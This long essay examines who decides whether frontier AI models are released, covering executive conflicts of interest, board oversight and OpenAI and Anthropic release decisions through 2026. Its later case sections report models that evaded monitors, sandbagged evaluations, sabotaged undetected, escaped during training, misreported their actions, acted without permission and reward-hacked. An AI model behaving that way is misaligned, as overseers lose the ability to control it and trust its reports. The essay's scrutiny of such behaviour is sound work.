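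There are exceptions. A company may need to replace a model quickly because attackers have found a way around its safeguards, or give defenders a tool before a rival's model helps criminals exploit the same flaws. In such cases holding back a release can itself cause harm, and a rule that always favours delay would be wrong. The board could prepare for them by approving in advance the conditions for an emergency release, or by keeping two or three directors on call. That would not be as quick as one executive's decision, but it would be quick enough for most launches. So the second premise gives good support to a fast power to stop, and much less to a fast power to release. (Whether the two powers should belong to different people is a larger question.)

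Speed also depends on practice. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for safety drills at least once a year to prepare staff for emergencies. The 2025 version gave priority instead to continuous attempts to break the company's own safeguards. Those attempts may well find more technical flaws, but they do not give a chief executive and a board practice in making decisions together at short notice.

### Who can see the whole decision?

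The third premise starts from the fact that tests often fail to settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish. Someone has to decide without a clear answer, and a company that waited for certainty might never release anything.

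Different departments also assess the considerations on each side. Safety staff can estimate how often a filter fails, security staff how easily a thief could copy the model, and finance staff what a delay costs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they look at AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses". A safety committee with a narrow brief would look through only one of them. It might refuse a model that would do far more good than harm, because nobody would hold it responsible for the lost benefits.

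This is probably the best argument for giving the chief executive a large part in the decision. But a release involves two judgments. The first is a finding about how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. The second is a choice about whether to accept that risk for the sake of the benefits. Revenue and competition may have some place in the choice, but they should not influence the finding, because a competitor's upcoming launch does not make a bioweapon harder to make.

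Someone who decides both whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and whether to launch it can let a preference for launching influence the safety judgment, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI's rules increase this risk because they have no provision for declaring a model insufficiently safe but worth launching anyway. A chief executive who wants to launch therefore has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI evidently knew that such pressures exist, since its 2023 drills were supposed to include tests of its emergency responses against the "pressures of our business or our culture".

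Defenders can answer that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the safety finding first and the chief executive only weighs it. That would be a good division of labour if the finding were binding, but leadership can reject it or decide without the SAG, so the separation depends on the chief executive's self-restraint. It would help, as a modest change, to require a chief executive who departs from the SAG's finding to record whether they disagree about the danger or accept it for other reasons, so that directors know which they are reviewing.

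The chief executive probably does not see everything, either. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its autumn pause set it back against competitors and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. The chief executive may therefore be guessing about rivals' conduct much as a director would. A company can put most of the other information in a briefing. Directors mostly lack time and technical knowledge, which is a good reason to give them better support and let the chief executive make the proposal, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a decision that could harm thousands of people.

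### What a board can authorise

The fourth premise describes company law largely correctly, and directors have good reasons not to manage the company themselves. A board that settled every product question would do it badly and would then be judging its own work.

The standard theory of boards does not support leaving the largest decisions to management alone. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that when managers do not bear most of the consequences of their decisions, an organisation should separate proposing and carrying out decisions from ratifying and monitoring them. Managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board ratifies and monitors the important ones and hires and fires the top managers. Fama and Jensen were concerned with shareholders' money, but their reasoning applies at least as well to a catastrophic risk, most of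 which falls on people outside the company.

On this view, the power to dismiss the chief executive adds to the power to ratify but cannot replace it. Dismissal comes after the decision and cannot undo an attack, so it protects the public only if the threat of dismissal makes the chief executive more careful beforehand. That depends on whether the board could carry out the threat, which is doubtful where a founder controls the votes.

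One could reply that a board that gives its chief executive final authority has approved a whole class of decisions in advance, and that it keeps control because it can reverse them. Boards routinely do this with ordinary spending, usually up to a limit. OpenAI's chief executive has no comparable limit on the risk he may accept without the board's consent, except the framework's standards, which he interprets.

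The reviewers also have to be independent of the person they review. When OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). That September, it became an independent oversight committee without him, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The change was an improvement, and it is hard to justify unless the chief executive's decisions need scrutiny by someone else.

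Directors can authorise an executive to risk the company's money and reputation, but strangers who might die in an attack appointed neither the directors nor the executive. Elected governments have a better claim to speak for those people, though so far they have mostly left the decision with the companies. Altman and Brockman accept part of this point. InfoCom reported that their November post said society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They left open how anyone would enforce a limit and what part governments would play.

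## Revenue, rivalry and equity as conflicts of interest

A chief executive who decides whether a model is safe enough to launch usually stands to gain from launching it, which is a conflict of interest. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), Dennis Thompson defined the term as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's health. By this definition, the conflict exists whether or not it sways the decision, so saying that a chief executive has one does not accuse them of wrongdoing. Similarly, a federal judge in the United States who owns even one share in a company may not hear a case against it, even if the judge would have ruled fairly.

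People are bad at noticing their own bias, so rules like the one for judges don't rely on them to do it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues gave participants the file of a lawsuit over a road accident, assigned them to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and paid them extra if they guessed a judge's award accurately. The plaintiffs guessed much higher than the defendants, although both had read the same evidence. The gap was much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading the file. An executive who reads a safety report with a launch date already in mind resembles the participants who knew their side in advance.

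At a frontier developer, a chief executive's conflict of interest can come from the company's revenue, its race with rivals, or the executive's own holdings and pay. A remedy for one may not address the others. Selling the executive's shares, for example, would not remove the pressure to compete with other companies.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its filings show third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, up 47% from the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Delaying a launch costs far less than this because customers keep paying for existing models, but the company loses the extra revenue the new model would have earned.

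Most of Anthropic's costs would continue during a delay. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, or roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a pause of some months. But executives who have signed contracts on this scale need each model to sell better than the last. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reported that Anthropic warned investors that competitive pressure could draw it away from its mission.

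### A launch that breaks even

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can launch a model some months early and earn an extra $1 billion. The early launch carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs other people $10 trillion. (The figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such chances this precisely.)

The disaster would ruin the company, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Its expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which equals the gain, so the company breaks even in expectation. Everyone else bears an expected loss of 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. Even if the victims received the company's entire value in compensation, their expected loss would fall only to $9 billion.

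People who could never pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem.

In this example, the company's interest and the public's diverge when the chance of disaster is between 0.01% and 0.1%. The company profits from the launch if the chance is below 0.1% ($1 billion divided by $1 trillion), but the expected harm to others exceeds that gain unless the chance is below 0.01% ($1 billion divided by $10 trillion). Safety tests cannot distinguish a chance of one in 2,000 from one in 20,000, so an executive who wants to believe the lower figure will rarely see firm evidence against it.

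A defender of the launch could fairly object that revenue understates the benefits. If the model brought its users another $20 billion in cures and cheaper software, the launch would be worthwhile by this calculation. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who would suffer. Counting these benefits also gives the company a reason to estimate them generously.

Rivalry widens the gap. If the delay would also let a competitor take customers worth $4 billion, the company gains $5 billion by launching early and breaks even at a 0.5% chance of disaster. At that probability, the expected loss to others is $50 billion.

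### What the chief executives own

Shares give an executive a proportional part of the company's gains and losses. In the example above, someone who owns 2% of the company gains $20 million from the early launch and loses an expected $20 million from the disaster. Equity therefore aligns the executive's interests with the company's, but neither the executive's calculation nor the company's includes the harm to strangers.

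Dario Amodei owns about 240.6 million Anthropic shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported a first-day closing price of just over $97, which made Amodei's holding worth about $23.3 billion. The Tech Portal reported that the co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. This slightly reduces the conflict of interest, because a reckless launch that raised the price for a month would not benefit someone who had to wait a year to sell.

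In October 2024, Anthropic made another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan owns 242.4 million shares. If he still has the post, the two people who must agree on a risk decision have almost identical financial interests, so requiring a second signature offers little protection against this conflict.

Sam Altman holds no equity in OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that his salary is around $76,000 a year and that the stake held by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Altman now regrets turning equity down and has called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing", presumably because people suspect a hidden motive when they cannot see an obvious one. Fortune estimated his wealth at $3.1 billion, according to Kenh14's *Mức lương của CEO OpenAI thấp hơn nhiều nhân viên*. It comes largely from outside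 investments, including the forum Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion.

Some of these companies do business with OpenAI. When OpenAI licensed Reddit's content in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that another executive had led the deal and OpenAI's independent directors had approved it. This was the right way to handle the conflict, but OpenAI's framework does not require the directors' approval to launch a model that could kill thousands of people.

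Many of the people around Altman do have a stake. According to Kenh14, OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so the members of the Safety Advisory Group probably own shares even though the chief executive they advise does not. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board oversees safety, held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 10% fall in their value would cost the Foundation about 400 times the $41 million it gave in grants that year. The directors don't personally own these holdings, but they have a reason to protect their value if they plan to do good with them.

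Elon Musk is the largest shareholder in SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. When SpaceX absorbed xAI that February, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of the business at $1 trillion, so delaying a Grok model probably affects Musk's fortune less than delaying a Claude model affects Amodei's. Musk's pay award at Tesla could also be worth about $1 trillion in shares if the company reaches a market value of $8.5 trillion and meets a series of operating targets.

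Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and receives no new share awards, but he owns roughly 13% of Meta, which has been public since 2012, and most of his fortune depends on it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, receives much of his pay in stock of its parent, Alphabet, also a long-established public company. In the award announced in December 2022, 60% of the stock depended on how well Alphabet's shares did compared with those of other large American companies. Alphabet does not publish what it pays Demis Hassabis. Meta and Alphabet both earn most of their money from advertising, which should make a single model launch less urgent, though both have invested enormous sums in AI.

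Most of these executives have promised to give away much of their wealth. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs, and Zuckerberg and his wife have pledged 99% of their Meta shares. Altman and Musk have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate at least half. These pledges make personal luxury a weaker motive, but an executive who wants to fund medical research still has more to spend if the share price rises. The Giving Pledge is also not legally binding, and donors choose when to pay.

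### Rivalry without shares

A chief executive without equity would still have other reasons to launch. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers tend to expand their companies beyond the size that is best for shareholders, because growth gives the managers control of more resources. The head of a leading AI company meets presidents, attracts the best researchers and may expect a place in history. Coming second to a rival threatens all of this. Researchers who prefer to work on the best model may leave, and investors may lose patience.

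Altman seems aware of the danger. In September 2026 he told Fortune, "We cannot allow ego, profit incentives or anything else to get in our way," as translated in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Ръководителят на OpenAI не отрече, че ИИ може да унищожи човечеството*. This is sensible, but it depends on Altman himself noticing when ego has got in the way.

An executive without equity may even be less cautious about the risk of a disaster. A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic would wipe out most of Amodei's wealth. If OpenAI failed in a similar way, Altman would lose his position and reputation but keep much of his outside portfolio. It is hard to know which arrangement leads to better decisions, because equity gives an executive more to gain from an ordinary launch, as most launches are, and more to lose from a disaster.

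Rivalry also has benefits. In their post of 30 November, which OpenAI published under the company's name as well as theirs, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A developer without competitors could take as long as it liked over safety, but nobody else could check its claims or offer an alternative.

### Competitors in the written rules

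Some frameworks openly take competitors into account. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival developing a dangerous model, even if the rival has not released it. The adjustment applies to the level of safeguards OpenAI requires across that whole capability area, such as biology, and not only to one product.

This is defensible because, if anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, strict filters on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest biologists and stop few attackers. OpenAI adds that a rival's release of such a model limits how much its own safeguards can reduce the danger.

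However, because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, the minimum it must meet falls with the rival's standards. Suppose that safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a careless competitor launches at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 and still keep its promise, and a third company with the same rule could do the same. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise is supposed to prevent this, but the careless launch has already raised the risk, and one more change can look small beside it. Each company would compare its launch with a world in which the others have already launched, rather than one in which everyone held back.

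Appendix A of Anthropic's policy instead makes commitments that depend on how close and how careful the company's rivals are, mainly for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic promises to delay while it is clearly ahead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it also promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

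The appendix omits the most worrying case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic doesn't commit to delaying in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. An executive who is unsure whether a rival is two months behind or six has a financial reason to assume two, because the commitment to delay ends when the company loses its lead.

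If Anthropic does justify going ahead partly by the danger that rivals already pose, it must publish its reasoning in the Risk Report. The report has to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, state the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI requires only an acknowledgement and some evidence that its safeguards are better. Anthropic's rule is stronger because it lets readers check whether competition was the real reason, and because it asks a company that blames the race to show that it tried to slow it. (It also triggers approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.)

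### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop if safeguards were late, whatever its rivals did. Its policy of October 2024 still included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 replaced this with the commitments in Appendix A and a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone because of a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare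 for.

Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, told TIME that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also feared that without fixed thresholds that force a halt, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that prompts anyone to give a warning.

Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals would be willing to continue during its pause, that they are less careful, and that the pause wouldn't change their behaviour. The first two assumptions are plausible for at least some competitors, but the third is more doubtful. Sega reported, citing Bloomberg, that Altman told OpenAI's staff in early September that the company was ready to slow down and hoped others would follow, and within days Amodei was also calling for a slowdown. This suggests that a public pause might influence rivals more than Anthropic assumed in February, although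 it doesn't prove that one statement caused the other.

The timing of the change is also uncomfortable, because an unconditional promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive. Anthropic withdrew its promise as the prospect of an expensive stop came closer. The argument for withdrawing it also favoured Anthropic's business. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but people who stand to gain from a conclusion should expect outsiders to examine it more closely.

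OpenAI and Anthropic have since voluntarily paused some training, but only for weeks, whereas a promise to wait for adequate safeguards could have required a pause of a year or more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident in the safety of the company's systems, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This promise is stronger than anything in the policy, but Anthropic's investors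 and trustees cannot readily hold him to it because he made it in a speech.

According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that common safety standards would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. If they are right, the current lack of such standards is a reason to doubt that any chief executive can ignore competition for long.

### Do markets and courts punish recklessness?

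The risk of destroying the company restrains a chief executive from rushing a dangerous model to market. Part of this restraint comes from customers. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so losing one or two would hurt. A bank that uses Claude to write software will care a great deal if the model leaks its data or damages its systems. It has much less reason to leave if the model might help a stranger make a pathogen, and if its competitors are using the most capable model, it has a reason to want that model early.

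Reputation also works best against frequent, visible failures. A chatbot that insults people embarrasses its maker within hours, and the company fixes it. When a company takes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and no catastrophe follows, the public cannot see the risk and so cannot punish the company for taking it.

Liability can do better, because a court can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. Suppose the disaster in the earlier example cost $100 billion and had a 1% chance of happening. The expected harm would be $1 billion, and a company worth $1 trillion that had to pay in full would bear all of it, which would remove the conflict between the company and the public. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so liability could in theory cover the lower end of that range.

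A company's market value would collapse in a disaster, just when victims needed the money, and its cash holdings are much smaller than that value. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If such suits can succeed before a disaster, they will restrain developers more than having to compensate victims afterwards.

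Some executives also point to money they have chosen not to make. In September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair a month later that if putting the mission first made the share price fall, "then it falls". If a chief executive delayed a listing worth tens of billions of dollars for the sake of safety, that would be good evidence against the worry that revenue influences safety decisions.

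But the explanation came late. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that for months OpenAI had been expected to list in 2027, and that in June the reported reason was that Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation. According to Sega, the New York Times reported that month that OpenAI's leaders had decided to wait after watching SpaceX's shares jump and then fall below their offer price. Safety may well have become a further reason by September, but waiting also made financial sense, so the postponement doesn't show what Altman would do if safety and revenue conflicted.

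## What companies have released and withheld, and who decided

OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing is hard to interpret because postponing was both cautious and financially advantageous. Decisions to release or withhold models can be more informative, since developers often publish test results beforehand and outsiders can see what happened afterwards. It is much harder to find out who made each decision and what it cost.

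### GPT-2, the first Claude and GPT-4o

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could turn a short prompt into a passable news story, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. This was largely a guess, since nobody had yet had such a model to misuse. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built and published a copy. The delay did OpenAI little harm because it had no product to sell yet. Some researchers dismissed the staged release as publicity. OpenAI used "we" when explaining the decision and didn't say who had made it.

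Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and, by its own later account, chose to use it for safety research instead of launching it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and quickly became the best-known company in the field, while Claude did not reach the public until March 2023. In this case the decision has been publicly attributed to the chief executive, in a 2024 TIME profile of Anthropic that described Amodei as worried about setting off a race. The profile appeared when a reputation for caution was helping Anthropic win customers, but the delay itself is not in doubt. The race began within months anyway. Waiting may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though nobody can know how a little-known start-up's chatbot would have fared.

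OpenAI seems to have hurried in May 2024. Two months after it launched GPT-4o, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risk into a single week to keep to its launch date. One employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. (Google's annual developer conference opened the day after the launch.)

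That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model Medium for persuasion, and its 2023 framework permitted release at that level. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have released a model that its rules prohibited, but testing shortened to a week would have left little time to notice one. It is not publicly known who set the release date or whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) objected to it.

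### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 but held back Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on hard problems. Subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan got Deep Think a few weeks later, after delays for safety evaluations, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Because Google delayed only an expensive extra, it still got most of the commercial benefit of launching Gemini 3 when it did.

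That benefit alarmed OpenAI enough that Altman declared a "code red" and ordered staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The company reportedly shelved work on advertising and shopping agents. OpenAI then sped up the launch of GPT-5.2 to counter Gemini 3 and released it in December, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*.

Altman is clearly on record as changing the company's priorities. That does not show he approved a release on thinner safety evidence, and neither account describes shortened tests. On launch day he said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics "less than feared", so the hurry may have been unnecessary even on commercial grounds.

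### Limited access to Mythos, and a delay at Meta

Anthropic took a middle course between releasing and withholding Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. In March 2026, the company was privately warning senior American officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026). In April, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview, and in June it released a safer version. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying at the June launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

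Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales, and its most capable version remained restricted. But limited access also has commercial benefits, because warning governments about a model's power advertises it, and the chosen customers get something their competitors cannot buy. The danger was still probably real, since OpenAI reported similar abilities in its own model that summer. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) presumably approved both releases, but a product executive explained the June release.

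Mark Zuckerberg himself said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. This supported his argument, because a company that already delays models when necessary seems to need no outside rule. Without test results or the original launch date, outsiders can't judge how dangerous the model was or how much Meta lost by delaying it.

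### OpenAI's pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was still tightening its security after the Hugging Face attack when it began to worry about its next model, Astra. On the evening of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

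This and the two-week pause in reinforcement learning were a substantial interruption. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It added that many Astra workloads were still on hold. Ten days later, it restarted its largest training run.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning and two days after it confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests before the release, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56%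 of tests, while Astra never did.

A refusal rate of 91.5% gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If every trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about half the time for someone who tried eight. OpenAI also added filters, treated risky accounts more strictly, and limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI also added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, but Astra was better than Sol at evading it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this finding on launch day, in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in the first place. That defence is reasonable,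 but it relies on behavioural tests that a deceptive model might also learn to pass.

OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch briefing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) Neither OpenAI nor Axios said that Altman approved the release, though he may well have.

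OpenAI gave something up by being cautious. A spokesperson said that Astra had been "delayed a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Forlini also reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it was restricting the features it most wanted to sell. But Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models the same week, and a longer delay would have left OpenAI behind.

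The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. The two sets of tests may have measured different situations, but the disagreement suggests that OpenAI's tests were incomplete.

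OpenAI's next pause came after another model in training escaped on 20 September. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026) reports that the pause lasted until 1 October. Mint reported that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm about a critical security boundary. Staff either did not classify this alert as that serious or missed the target.

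Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training after their incidents, but were also said to be working on more powerful models. Such a pause is therefore narrower than it may sound.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model after researchers raised concerns. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and at times misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

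Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the public explanation in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, but OpenAI apparently had not found a way to keep that persistence without the unauthorised behaviour.

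News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra or only postponed it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called the decision a delay, but Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. By November, OpenAI was describing the decision as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time".

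Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra made little difference to customers. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame (2026), so customers waited less than seven extra weeks for a new flagship. OpenAI also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation, so the delay affected only the top of its range. The company lost some weeks of sales of a better flagship, and presumably the chance to show it at its developer conference on 29 September.

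GPT-6.2 Astra is in some respects more worrying than the model OpenAI had released in September. It is rated Critical in cybersecurity and is the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). High in this category means roughly that the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. InfoCity did not report how the model did on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Those results would be the most useful evidence on whether the hold had achieved its purpose.

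OpenAI had a strong commercial case for launching. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. It also charged 20% less per token than it had for GPT-6 Astra. A day after the launch, OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements slow the pace of releases. That claim is consistent with a strong commercial case, since OpenAI might have launched even sooner without the requirements.

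### Models that stay inside the company

Axios, citing more than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions, reported on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable unreleased models. According to Infobae, these people said that stronger models become better at cheating to obtain rewards in training, even if that means getting around safety barriers, and that some models give false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

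Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These concerns are worth taking seriously because people inside a company may see warning signs long before outsiders do, but they aren't evidence that executives have already put profit first. The employees were anonymous, and the Axios report included no response from executives to that accusation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

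One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would prevent misuse by customers but leave the dangers of internal use, especially if employees used the model for research on its successor. The public may not hear about any of the risky decisions made along the way. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also mentioned a delay in the initial training of a recent model. Neither company had announced a general halt.

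### Who is on record as deciding

The table separates the people who explained each decision from anyone publicly identified as having made it.

| Decision | Who explained it | Who is on record as deciding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release (2019) | OpenAI | Nobody named |
| First Claude, held back (2022) | Anthropic and Amodei | Amodei |
| GPT-4o, shortened tests (2024) | Anonymous employees; an OpenAI spokesperson | Nobody named |
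| Gemini 3 Deep Think, delayed (2025) | Google | Nobody named |
| Claude Mythos, restricted, then a safer version (2026) | Anthropic; Dianne Penn in June | Nobody named |
| Muse model, delayed (2026) | Zuckerberg | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's training pauses (2026) | OpenAI | Nobody named |
| GPT-6 Astra, released (2026) | OpenAI, with Brockman at the launch | Nobody named |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld (2026) | Saachi Jain | Nobody named |
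| GPT-6.2 Astra, released (2026) | OpenAI | Nobody named |

If OpenAI followed its own framework, Altman or someone he designated approved the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The framework is less useful for determining who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, because a decision not to launch need not reach that level. A team can drop a model before anyone proposes releasing it, so Altman may never have had to decide. It is equally possible that he stopped a launch that others wanted. People are guessing when they cite GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that Altman puts safety first, or GPT-4o as proof that he doesn't.

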